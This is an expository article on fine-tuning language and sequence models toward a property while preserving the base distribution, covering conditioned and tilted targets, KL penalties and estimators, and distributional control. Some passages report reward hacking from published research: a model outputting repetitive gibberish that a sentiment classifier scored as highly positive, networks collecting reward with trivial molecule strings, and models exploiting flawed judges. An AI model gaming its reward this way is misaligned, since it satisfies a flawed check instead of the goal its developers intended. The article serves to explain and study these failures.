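# Fine-tuning sequence models toward a target property while preserving their learned distribution

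## What it means to keep a model's distribution

A sequence model assigns a probability to every possible sequence of some kind, such as sentences, melodies, or molecules and proteins written as strings of symbols. Large language models are the best-known examples. Developers first train a base model on a large collection of sequences until its probabilities roughly match how often patterns occur in that collection. They often then want its outputs to have a narrower property, such as replies without swear words or molecules that dissolve in water. The usual method is fine-tuning, which continues training from the base model's parameters and changes them until the outputs have that property.

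Fine-tuning a model toward a target property tends to damage the rest of what the base model learned. The fine-tuned model may show the property every time but keep producing the same few outputs, or it may assign 99% probability to answers that are right far less often. Researchers have tried several methods for adding the property while keeping the distribution. To judge these methods, we need to know what "keeping the distribution" could mean, since adding a new property must change the distribution somewhat.

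### Learning a distribution token by token

Most sequence models split a sequence x into tokens (words or pieces of words in text, notes in a melody) and compute the probability of each token from the tokens before it. The chain rule of probability then gives the probability of the whole:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The rule factorises every distribution over sequences exactly. In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) explain that this format lets the model produce an exact sample in one left-to-right pass, and that the model's probabilities only have to add up to 1 over the next token, not over all possible sequences.

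Training the base model means adjusting its parameters to make the training sequences as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. The logarithm turns the product above into a sum, so the loss is a sum of penalties, −log p(next token | earlier tokens), one for each position. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. For example, suppose the next token at some position is A 70% of the time. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.611 there. One that gives it 0.9 has an average loss of 0.765, because its penalty is much larger in the 30% of cases where another token follows.

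The excess, 0.154, is an instance of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)]

The KL divergence KL(q‖p) is the average, under q, of log(q/p). It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The average training loss equals KL(data‖p) plus a constant that depends only on the data, so lowering the loss is the same as moving the model p closer to the data distribution in this sense. A finite model trained on finite data never matches that distribution exactly.

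Fine-tuning often replaces this objective with a reward, a number r(x) for each complete sequence. The reward may come from a rule, a program such as a chemistry simulator, or a second model trained on human judgements. The simplest reward is a yes-or-no check, b(x), which equals 1 if x has the property and 0 if not. Reinforcement learning then samples sequences from the model and makes the high-reward ones more probable. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that expected reward contains no term for the distribution. If one sequence scores highest, the best possible model produces only that sequence, and neither better exploration nor a perfect reward changes this. With a yes-or-no check, any mixture of passing sequences earns the full reward, so a model that produces only one passing sequence scores as well as a model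 that produces many. The paper lists reports of the resulting loss of fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

### The conditioned target

Write p0 for the base model and suppose that 30% of its samples have the property. A fine-tuned model π that always has the property must take away the other 70% of the probability and put it somewhere. The whole distribution cannot survive that. What can survive is the relative probabilities among sequences that do have the property: if the base model made one of them twice as probable as another, the fine-tuned model can do so too. That is preservation, and only one distribution has it while also having the property every time:

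p*(x) = p0(x) b(x) / Z

Here Z is the total base probability of sequences with the property, or in other words the acceptance rate, the chance that a base sample passes the check. This p* is the conditioned target, plain conditional probability applied to a whole model. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Replies with a curse get probability zero, and all the others keep their old probabilities up to the factor 1/Z. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) has the same aim: satisfy hard constraints while preserving the model's underlying distribution. (A graded reward leads to a softer relative, the tilted target, which reweights sequences instead of cutting some of them out.)

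Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, arrived at p* from another side. They asked which of all the distributions that meet a constraint is closest to the base model in KL divergence, and drew on an existing theorem that there is exactly one. For a yes-or-no property the argument takes two lines. If π always has the property, then every sequence it can produce satisfies p0(x) = Z·p*(x). Put that into the definition of KL(π‖p0) and it splits:

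KL(π‖p0) = KL(π‖p*) + ln(1/Z)

The last term does not depend on π. It is the minimum divergence from the original model needed to have the property, and any excess is π's divergence from the target. Khalifa and colleagues call the general version a Pythagorean identity, since KL divergence behaves here like a squared distance with a right angle at p*.

In a minimal example, sequences have two tokens, each A or B, and the property is "ends in B". The base model gives AB probability 0.2 and BB 0.1. Their total, Z, is 0.3, so the target distribution gives them 2/3 and 1/3. Two other models also produce only sequences that end in B, but with different probabilities. One always produces AB, and the other produces AB and BB equally often.

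| | Base | Target | Always AB | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 0.2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| BA | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| KL(π‖p0), from the base | 0 | 1.204 | 1.609 | 1.263 |
| KL(π‖p*), reverse KL | infinite | 0 | 0.405 | 0.059 |
| KL(p*‖π), forward KL | 1.204 | 0 | infinite | 0.057 |

The target's divergence from the base is ln(1/0.3) = 1.204 nats, and the collapsed model's is ln(1/0.2) = 1.609 nats. The difference, ln(3/2) = 0.405 nats, equals the collapsed model's divergence from the target, as the identity requires. A check of only the last token gives the same result for both models.

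The even split in the table is more varied than the target but still fails to preserve the distribution, because it produces BB too often. Variety and preservation usually decrease together, but they are different quantities. Divergence from the base model is also a poor measure of damage unless the unavoidable part is subtracted. If only one base sample in a million has the property, even a model that preserves the distribution perfectly diverges from the base by 13.8 nats.

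### Which way round to measure

The last two rows of the table differ greatly for the collapsed model because KL depends on the order of its arguments. Reverse KL, KL(π‖p*), averages over the fine-tuned model's outputs, while forward KL, KL(p*‖π), averages over the target's. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning diffusion models, explains that if the fine-tuned model gives zero probability to an output that the target contains, forward KL is infinite, but that output contributes nothing to reverse KL. The paper concludes that under reverse KL a model can collapse to one mode (one cluster of outputs) "without penalty".

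Reverse KL does penalize a model for dropping an output. The missing output's own term is zero, but its probability has to go to the remaining outputs, whose terms grow. Always producing AB gives a reverse KL of 0.405 nats. In general, a model that drops a share s of the target and keeps the rest in proportion has a reverse KL of ln(1/(1−s)). Losing the rarest 1% of the target therefore gives a reverse KL of about 0.01 nats, which a slightly higher reward could easily outweigh. The penalty is very small for rare outputs, which are the most at risk of being lost.

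Neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the two divergences differ in degree. A model that produces AB 99% of the time and BB 1% has a reverse KL of 0.356 and a forward KL of 0.905. As BB gets rarer, the reverse KL levels off near 0.405 while the forward KL keeps increasing.

Both divergences are zero only at p*, so a fine-tuning run that reached its optimum would end there whichever one it minimised. The direction matters because real runs stop before the optimum. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, matches the two directions to the two common ways of fine-tuning. Supervised training on examples minimises forward KL and tends to spread probability over everything in the examples, whereas reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the base model minimises reverse KL and tends to concentrate probability on part of the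 target. The book cautions that supervised training does not necessarily forget less, because training a model to cover new examples can pull probability away from old abilities, while minimising reverse KL can move some of the model's own samples toward the target and leave the rest where they were.

Reverse KL is also easier to estimate than forward KL. It requires samples from the fine-tuned model, which take little compute to generate, while forward KL requires samples from the target, which are usually unavailable. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) develops ways to bound the divergence in both directions, partly to detect reinforcement learning methods that drop modes.

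### Why exact conditioning needs look-ahead

The formula for p* determines the relative probability of any two sequences, but it does not give a way to generate them. A sequence model generates tokens from left to right, and the check b(x) applies only to the finished sequence.

Let h(prefix) be the probability, under the base model, that a sequence with this beginning will have the property once complete. Bayes' rule then gives the target's next-token probabilities:

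p*(token | prefix) = p0(token | prefix) · h(prefix + token) / h(prefix)

The target probability of each token is its base probability multiplied by the chance of success after the token and divided by the chance before it. In the two-token example, the base model starts with A with probability 0.7. The chance of ending in B is 0.3 before the first token and 0.2/0.7 = 0.286 after an A, so the target starts with A with probability 0.7 × 0.286/0.3 = 0.667. It starts with B with probability 0.3 × 0.333/0.3 = 0.333. At the second position, the factor for B raises its probability to 1. When the factors for both positions are multiplied together, the intermediate values of h cancel, leaving b(x)/Z, the factor in the definition of p*.

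A common, simpler method misses the adjustment at the first token. It runs the base model and, at each step, deletes the tokens that would break the constraint and rescales the others. Here nothing is forbidden at the first position, so A keeps its 0.7, and the result is AB 70%, BB 30%. This is close to the target only because A and B lead to success about equally often. If the base model followed A with B just 1% of the time, the target would start with A in 6.5% of cases, but the shortcut would still do so in 70%. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) describes the resulting sequences as locally likely rather than globally likely. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) notes that deleting a banned word at every step guarantees its absence but gives a different distribution from the conditioned one. Fine-tuning, by contrast, cannot guarantee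 the word's absence, because it never brings the word's probability to exactly zero.

It is hard to compute h exactly. Its value at any prefix is the average of its values after each possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities, but the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, proved that exact computation is hard even when the only condition is that the sequence ends at a given length. Their proof builds a model that emits m fair coin flips, which assign true or false to the m variables of a logical formula. The model stops at once if the assignment satisfies the formula and otherwise continues for another token. The probability of stopping at length m+1 is then the number of solutions divided by 2^m. An efficient way to compute this probability exactly for every such model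 would therefore give an efficient way to count the solutions of any formula, and no such method is known.

This worst-case result does not rule out good approximations for an ordinary language model and an ordinary constraint. Some conditions are also easy to impose. Fixing how a sequence begins takes no look-ahead, because generation starts from that beginning. For models in which each token depends only on the last few, conditions like Pachet and Roy's allow an exact calculation.

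For large models, h can only be approximated. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a small classifier to do this, using the beginnings of texts labelled by whether the complete text had the property. They tested it on the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, giving the system the first line and having it write a second that scanned, rhymed and ended a sentence. In one case the line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables "clear" was already a reasonable next word, but the system put "pretty" first, so that "clear" fell on the tenth. The system succeeded on 44% of the couplets, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned version of the same language model and none for the unmodified model. These success rates don't show whether the successful lines occurred in the proportions given by p*.

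A fine-tuned model has the same problem. To match p*, it must encode in its parameters the effect of h at every prefix, including prefixes that were rare in training.

### Preservation and calibration

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match real frequencies, so that it is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) apply this standard definition to language models and explain why base models tend toward calibration. If a model were right on only 60% of those questions, lowering its confidence on them would reduce the training loss, and long training should find such an easy improvement. They acknowledge that this argument assumes the improvement is easy to learn in training.

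A fine-tuned model can preserve the base model's distribution without being calibrated, because calibration compares a model with the world rather than with the base model. If fine-tuning perfectly preserves a base model that is overconfident about medicine, the fine-tuned model will be overconfident too. Even if the base model is well calibrated, preservation keeps only part of that calibration. Suppose the base probabilities in the two-token example match the data exactly. Every sequence from the conditioned target ends in B, compared with 30% of sequences in the data, so by design the target badly overestimates how often sequences end in B. But among sequences that end in B, the target correctly has two thirds beginning with A, while the collapsed model has all of them beginning with A.

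Some papers use "calibrated" differently. In *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) call a model calibrated when the average of some statistic over its samples equals a value chosen in advance, for instance when a given share of generated proteins has a certain structure. They note that this differs from the usual meaning. In their sense, the model that always produces AB is perfectly calibrated to the constraint "100% end in B". Their separate requirement that the model also be as close as possible to the base in KL divergence rules that model out.

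### Why anyone wants the distribution kept

The plainest reason to preserve a model's distribution is variety, since a chemist who asks for a hundred candidate molecules has little use for a hundred copies of one. Korbak and colleagues argue that the distribution matters even in translation or summarisation, where the user wants a single good output. One reason is that the spread of a model's probabilities indicates how far to trust it, which is useful where mistakes are serious. They add that the single most probable output is often a poor one. Better procedures draw many samples and compare them, for example by taking the final answer that most lines of reasoning reach, but a collapsed model's samples are too alike for the comparison to help.

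The remaining reason is that checks and rewards have flaws. Dai and Du observe that limiting how far a model moves from the base also limits how much it can exploit an inaccurate check. In the conditioned target, no sequence can be more than 1/Z times as probable as it was in the base model. Suppose the check wrongly accepts junk that makes up one in a thousand base samples. If one sample in ten is a genuine success, junk makes up about 1% of the target, whereas a model trained on reward alone could produce only junk and score just as well. But if only one sample in ten thousand is a genuine success, a fine-tuned model that matched the target perfectly would produce about 91% junk.

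## Melodies and molecules: reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, taught music theory to a neural network that could already write melodies by rewarding it for following the rules. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have overwritten what the network had learned from real songs, so they also penalized it for moving away from its original probabilities. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trace the use of this KL penalty on sequence models back to *Sequence Tutor*. The penalty later became a standard part of training language models from human feedback.

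### The melody tutor

The base model was a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory forward. It learned from the melodies of 30,000 songs and predicted the next note with 92% accuracy. But the melodies it generated were dull, and 63% of their notes fell in stretches that repeated one note too often.

The researchers took a set of rules from a composition textbook. A melody should stay in key, start on the tonic (the key's home note), resolve its large leaps, reach its highest note only once, and repeat short motifs. Each rule added or subtracted points. The researchers considered the rules an incomplete account of good music, so they wanted the network to keep its knowledge of real songs. They froze one copy of it to supply p0 and trained another to maximise

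E[r(x)]/c − KL(π‖p0)

Multiplying this by c gives the expected reward minus c times the KL divergence, so c is the penalty strength β. They chose c = 0.5 because the resulting melodies sounded best to them.

To train the network, they had it estimate the value of each possible next note, meaning the points it earns now plus the points the rest of the melody can earn. Write s for the notes so far, a for the next note, and s′ and a′ for the same things one step later. The discount γ makes later points count for less. They compared three rules for computing the values:

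Q(s,a) = log p0(a|s) + r(s,a)/c + γ max Q(s′,a′)

Ψ(s,a) = log p0(a|s) + r(s,a)/c + γ log Σ exp Ψ(s′,a′)

G(s,a) = r(s,a)/c + γ log Σ p0(a′|s′) exp G(s′,a′)

Q-learning is the simplest method. It treats the original log-probability of a note as extra reward and assumes that the best note will always be chosen next. The policy it learns is therefore deterministic and always plays the note with the highest value. Such a policy can't write varied melodies, so after training the researchers sampled notes in proportion to exp(Q).

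Ψ-learning adds the missing part of the KL divergence, the term −log π, which rewards the network for spreading its probability. This replaces the maximum with a "soft" maximum, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, and the network plays each note with probability proportional to exp(Ψ). G-learning separates the original model from the value, so that Ψ = log p0 + G, and plays each note with probability proportional to p0·exp(G). Substituting one equation into the other shows that the two rules have the same exact solution, so any difference in practice comes from how well the network learns it.

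Without a discount, exp(G) is the base model's average of exp(future reward/c) after a given note, a graded version of the look-ahead factor h that exact conditioning needs. But the melody experiments used γ = 0.5, so a reward ten notes ahead counted about a thousandth as much as an immediate one. Even a perfectly trained network would have looked ahead only a few notes.

### What happened to the melodies and molecules

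The researchers generated 100,000 melodies from each model and counted how often they followed the rules.

| | Original | Q-learning | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repeats | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Large leaps that the melody resolves | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
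| Melodies with a single highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |

Excessive repeats almost disappeared, and motifs became common. But all three versions played more notes outside the key than the original, and fewer of their melodies had a single highest note. Jaques and colleagues point to the size of the rewards, since an excessive repeat lost 100 points while a single highest note earned only 3, at the end of the melody. The steep discount probably contributed too, because those 3 points hardly affected the value of earlier notes.

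In 192 ratings of pairs of melodies, online workers preferred each of the three tutored versions to the original by a statistically significant margin. They also preferred the Q-learning and Ψ-learning melodies to the G-learning ones.

The researchers measured the average log-probability of the network's new melodies under the original model to check whether it had kept what it learned from songs. A comparison network trained only on the rules fell to −3.65 per note, or a probability of about 1 in 38. Since there were 38 options at each step, the original model predicted that network's notes no better than chance. All three tutored versions scored higher.

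This is decent evidence that the penalty retained some of the learned distribution, but it doesn't show that the distribution was preserved. A network that played only the original model's most probable melody would score very well on this measure. G-learning had the highest average of the three, but it played outside the key almost 300 times as often as the original model. Nobody measured whether melodies that followed the rules kept their relative probabilities.

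The second experiment used molecules written as strings of characters, in which amphetamine, for example, is CC(N)Cc1ccccc1. Training raised the share of the network's strings that described a valid molecule from 30.3% to 35.8%. The reward also covered how readily the molecule dissolves in oil rather than water, how easy it is to synthesise, and how much it resembles a drug. The scores for oil solubility and ease of synthesis improved, but drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. Short, carbon-heavy strings are more likely to be valid and do well on the scores other than drug-likeness. The original network already favoured carbon, so training moved it toward simple molecules. The researchers had already added penalties for writing just "N" or a long run of "C", after noticing that the network could collect reward that way.

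### Why reward alone leads to collapse

Expected reward is highest when the top-scoring sequences have all the probability, however it is divided among them. But training favours the sequences that were more probable at the start, because an algorithm that learns from its own samples reinforces a sequence more often the more often it produces it. In the two-token example from the previous section, AB and BB both have the target property of ending in B, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. AB is reinforced twice as often at first, so its lead grows. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a theoretical analysis, likewise describes how a model trained without a KL penalty collapses onto the valid reasoning strategies that were most probable at the start.

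In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a language model to continue passages from novels, with a reward from a classifier that judged how positive the text was. Without a penalty, the model continued three unrelated passages with the same words, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated such text 99.97% positive. They then tried a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The outputs now varied but were still gibberish, because the bonus does not depend on which texts were likely under the base model.

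### The tilted target

The KL penalty does include that information. The objective is

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π‖p0)

where the average is over samples from π. Korbak and colleagues show that maximising J amounts to approximating a specific distribution. To see this, write both terms as one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(x) [r(x) − β log(π(x)/p0(x))]

Take −β outside the sum:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) [log(π(x)/p0(x)) − r(x)/β]

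Since r(x)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(x)/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) log[π(x) / (p0(x) exp(r(x)/β))]

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Let Z be its sum over all sequences, and divide by it to get the tilted target:

p*(x) = p0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The denominator is then Z·p*(x). The factor Z contributes a constant, because the probabilities π(x) add up to 1, and what remains is a KL divergence:

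J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖p*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, so J is highest when the reverse KL divergence from p* is zero, which happens only at π = p*. At this optimum, each sequence's probability is its base model probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. Two sequences with equal rewards therefore keep their relative probabilities. If their rewards differ by d, the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of exp(d/β).

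In the two-token example, let the reward be 1 for sequences that end in B and 0 for the others.

| | Base | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.5 | 0.330 | 0.00008 |
| AB | 0.2 | 0.359 | 0.6666 |
| BA | 0.2 | 0.132 | 0.00003 |
| BB | 0.1 | 0.179 | 0.3333 |
| Ends in B | 0.3 | 0.538 | 0.9999 |

At β = 1 the property holds 54% of the time, and at β = 0.1 about 99.99%. AB is twice as likely as BB at both settings, as it was in the base model. As β shrinks toward zero, the tilted target approaches the conditioned target, with AB at 2/3 and BB at 1/3. But at exactly β = 0 every mixture of AB and BB is optimal, so the objective no longer favours the one that preserves the base model's 2:1 ratio.

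With a small β, missing the right mixture also barely lowers the score. By the last equation, a model π scores β·KL(π‖p*) below the maximum. A model that always produces AB has a reverse KL of 0.405 nats from the target, so at β = 0.1 it loses 0.04, on a scale where having the property is worth 1. At β = 0.0001 it loses 0.00004, which would be very hard to detect amid training noise.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

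Korbak and colleagues read the formula for p* as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the likelihood of some evidence, and p* is the posterior. Suppose r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that a text x is inoffensive, and β = 1. Then exp(r(x)) is that probability, and p* is the base model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

For exp(r) to be a probability, r can't be positive. Subtracting 1 from all the rewards in the two-token example fixes this without changing the target. Sequences with the property then have a likelihood of 1, and the others have exp(−1/β). At β = 1 that is 0.37, weak evidence that raises the probability of the property only from 30% to 54%. A smaller β makes the same reward count as stronger evidence, and at β = 0.1 the likelihood for sequences without the property falls to 0.000045.

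Korbak and colleagues think this view explains the penalty better than reinforcement learning does. Reward maximisation degenerates without a divergence term, whereas methods that minimise a different divergence from a target distribution work well even though they are not reinforcement learning. They conclude that the penalised method succeeds because it approximates a distribution.

The main practical benefit of their view is that it separates choosing a target from approximating it. For a chatbot that must never curse, the natural choice is the conditioned target, with b(x) = 1 for replies without a curse and 0 for replies with one (the paper swaps the two values by mistake). A developer can then approximate the target by fine-tuning, or leave the model unchanged and discard replies that curse. A bad result can come from a target that doesn't match what the developer wanted or from a poor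 approximation of a good target, and the two problems need different fixes.

A bug in the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues shows what can happen when a model is trained toward the wrong target. The bug reversed the sign of the reward and also affected the penalty, but the penalty still kept the model close to natural language. Human raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write such text fluently, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

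The Bayesian view has limits, some of which Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. It gives little guidance on how to choose β, and it doesn't explain why reward in real training runs grows roughly with the square root of the divergence from the original model. The derivation also describes only the optimum, which a particular run may not reach. Ziegler and colleagues had tested whether training reached it on their positive-text task, where they knew the reward function and could estimate the tilted target's reward by reweighting many samples from the base model. After 2 million training samples, the length of their main experiments, the fine-tuned model got clearly less reward than the target at the same divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. They couldn't make the comparison at large divergences because reweighting would have taken too many samples.

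### From melodies to human feedback

Ziegler and colleagues mainly aimed to replace hand-written rules with human judgement. People chose the best of four continuations of a passage, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its score became the reward. With 5,000 such choices, the fine-tuned model's continuations beat the original's in 88% of comparisons for positive text and 86% for vivid description.

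The researchers gave three reasons for the penalty. It encourages variety, and it keeps the model near the kind of text the reward model learned to judge. The third was specific to these tasks. People rated only the style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences from the original model. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β by up to 2% per step to hold the divergence at 10 nats for positive text and 6 for descriptive text. This makes runs easier to compare, but the strength of the tilt is no longer set in advance.

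OpenAI used this penalty to train InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that the team first trained GPT-3 on example answers, then penalized KL divergence from the resulting model rather than from the original GPT-3. Reinforcement learning lowered scores on several public language tests, so the team added a term that rewards the model for assigning high probability to documents from GPT-3's original training data.

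This term continues the base model's own training objective during fine-tuning, so it ties the model to the data rather than to another model, as the KL penalty does. It worked better than a stronger KL penalty. For two reading-comprehension tests, the team found a weight for the data term that reversed the drop in scores with little loss of reward. Raising β instead reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores, even when the team measured the divergence from GPT-3 itself. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on responses to the fine-tuning prompts, which were mostly customer requests, while the data term covers all kinds of text. The final model still trailed GPT-3 on some tests, and test scores are weak evidence of whether fine-tuning preserved the base model's probabilities.

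### Estimating the penalty

Developers can't compute KL(π‖p0) exactly for a large language model, because it is a sum over all possible responses, so they estimate it from samples. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model receives the reward at the end of a response and a penalty of β·log(π/p0) at each token.

Shah and colleagues compare this estimate, known as K1, with a popular alternative, K3. If ρ = p0/π is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the sampled token, then

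K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

K1 and K3 both have the right average. Suppose the original model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. K1 is 0.182 for the first token and −0.223 for the second, while K3 is 0.016 and 0.027. Over samples from the fine-tuned model, both average 0.020, but K3 varies much less from sample to sample, which is why many developers prefer it.

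However, training requires the gradient of the penalty, and a good estimate of a quantity can give a bad estimate of its gradient. The model's parameters affect the KL divergence by determining both the ratio ρ for a given response and how often the model produces that response. Adding the estimate to the training loss accounts only for the effect on ρ, while adding it to the reward accounts only for the effect on the response's frequency.

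| Estimate and where it goes | Average effect | Training result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | The correct reverse-KL penalty | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | None, only noise | Often unstable |
| K3 in the loss | A forward-KL penalty on each token | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | The correct penalty plus a term that increases forward KL | Collapse |

K1's first effect averages to zero, so K1 works in the reward but provides no penalty in the loss. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models, puts K3 in the loss, which gives a different optimum from the tilted target. Suppose a model chooses among the four sequences of the two-token example in a single step. With K3 in the loss, the best such model still makes AB twice as likely as BB, but at β = 0.1 it has the property 93% of the time instead of 99.99%. Forward KL grows without limit as the probability of any base output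 approaches zero, so the model keeps more probability on sequences without the property.

Shah and colleagues tested the four combinations by training two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried. Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward gave more accurate models. For the 7-billion-parameter model at β = 0.05, its relative advantage averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions that were not part of the training.

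Shah and colleagues recommend K1 in the reward as the default, but they judge mainly by accuracy. Forward KL from the original model and entropy matter more when the goal is to preserve the distribution. In the 7-billion-parameter model, K3 in the loss was less accurate but left a lower forward KL and a higher entropy, so it kept more of the original distribution.

### How large β is now

Ziegler and colleagues used fixed KL coefficients of 0.1 and 0.03 for their summarisation tasks. Recent values are often smaller. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses 0.01 to train a model on trivia questions. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compares 0.005 with zero in models rewarded for their own certainty, and reports that the penalty moderately reduced collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

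Many developers now set β to zero. With a verifiable reward, such as a check of the final answer to a mathematics problem, there is no learned reward model whose training data the model must stay close to, and the penalty limits exploration. Dropping it also saves the memory needed for a second model. Shah and colleagues found that a higher β consistently lowered accuracy, and the run without a penalty did best in a test on predicting program inputs and outputs. Zero is also the default in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), where values up to 0.1 did not stop models from exploiting a flawed judge.

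Developers who keep the penalty often do so for stability. Large training runs save time by learning from responses that a slightly older version of the model produced. Shah and colleagues found that training on these outdated responses became unstable without a penalty, but a β of 0.005 stabilized it when they used K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a similar experience in *Ring-Zero*, where they trained a trillion-parameter model to reason. In the first stage they used a K3 penalty in the loss, with β = 0.0001. When they removed the penalty in a test on a 104-billion-parameter model, entropy collapsed and the reward eventually crashed. They dropped the penalty in later stages of the main run because they expected it to restrict exploration.

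Even in the first stage, the penalty tied the model directly to its original distribution for only the first 400 steps. Every 400 steps, Tang and colleagues replaced the reference model with the current model. If the penalty were a true reverse KL and each round reached its optimum, k rounds would produce a distribution proportional to p0(x) exp(k·r(x)/β), the same as one round with β divided by k. Using K3 in the loss gives a different optimum, but it also ties each round only to the previous round's result.

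## Biographies and proteins: setting the share of outputs with a property

A requirement that half of a model's biographies be about women applies to its output as a whole, so a yes-or-no check on individual biographies can't express it. Rewarding every biography of a woman doesn't work well either. Without a penalty, the share rises toward 100%, and with a KL penalty, the developer has to find the β that gives 50% by trial and error. Khalifa and colleagues developed Generation with Distributional Control, which lets the developer specify the share and then calculates how large the reward must be.

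### The nearest distribution with the right share

The method describes each sequence by one or more features φ(x). A feature can be a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a biography is about a woman, or a number, such as a classifier's score. For each feature, the developer specifies μ, its target average over the model's outputs. The average of a yes-or-no feature is the share of outputs that have it, so μ = 0.5 means half of them should and μ = 1 means all of them should.

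Many distributions have the right averages. Khalifa and colleagues chose the one with the smallest KL(π‖p0), which has the form

p*(x) = p0(x) exp(λ·φ(x)) / Z

Here λ contains one number for each feature, and λ·φ(x) is the sum of each feature times its number. This is a tilted target with λ·φ(x) in place of r(x)/β, except that the desired averages now determine λ. (If some averages are extreme, such as 100%, λ becomes infinite and the tilt turns into a hard cut.)

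To see why no other distribution is as close to the base model, take any distribution c with the right averages and split its divergence at p*:

KL(c‖p0) = KL(c‖p*) + average under c of log[p*(x)/p0(x)]

By the formula for p*, the logarithm in the last term is λ·φ(x) − log Z. Its average depends only on the averages of the features, and these are the same for c as for p*. The last term therefore has the same value under p*, where it is KL(p*‖p0):

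KL(c‖p0) = KL(c‖p*) + KL(p*‖p0)

This is the general form of the Pythagorean identity. Since KL(c‖p*) is positive unless c equals p*, every other distribution that meets the constraints is farther from the base model than p* is.

Suppose 10% of a base model's biographies are about women and the developer wants 50%. The tilt multiplies the probability of each of these biographies by exp(λ) before the division by Z, so λ must satisfy

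0.1·exp(λ) / (0.1·exp(λ) + 0.9) = 0.5

The solution is exp(λ) = 9, or λ = ln 9 ≈ 2.20. Z is then 1.8, so each biography of a woman becomes 9/1.8 = 5 times as probable, and each other biography becomes 5/9 times as probable. The divergence from the base model is 0.511 nats.

As with any tilted target, biographies with the same features keep their relative probabilities, but anything correlated with gender changes. If women in the base model's biographies are more likely than men to be actors, raising the share of women also raises the share of actors, unless the developer adds a second constraint to prevent it.

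### Fitting λ and training the model

In practice nobody knows the base model's exact shares, so the first step estimates them from samples. Khalifa and colleagues drew 20,000 sequences from the base model, gave each the weight exp(λ·φ(x)), and calculated the weighted average of the features:

Σ exp(λ·φ(x)) φ(x) / Σ exp(λ·φ(x))

This technique, self-normalised importance sampling, estimates averages under p* from samples of p0. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes the need to know Z. Gradient descent then adjusts λ until the weighted average is close to μ. If 2,000 of the 20,000 biographies are about women, the calculation is the same as in the example and gives λ = ln 9.

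The second step trains a model to generate sequences from p*. Khalifa and colleagues minimised forward KL, which calls for samples from the target. Since these are unavailable, the algorithm draws sequences from another model, the proposal q, and corrects for the difference with a weight. Each sample x moves the parameters in the direction that makes x more probable under π, by an amount proportional to

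P(x)/q(x), where P(x) = p0(x) exp(λ·φ(x))

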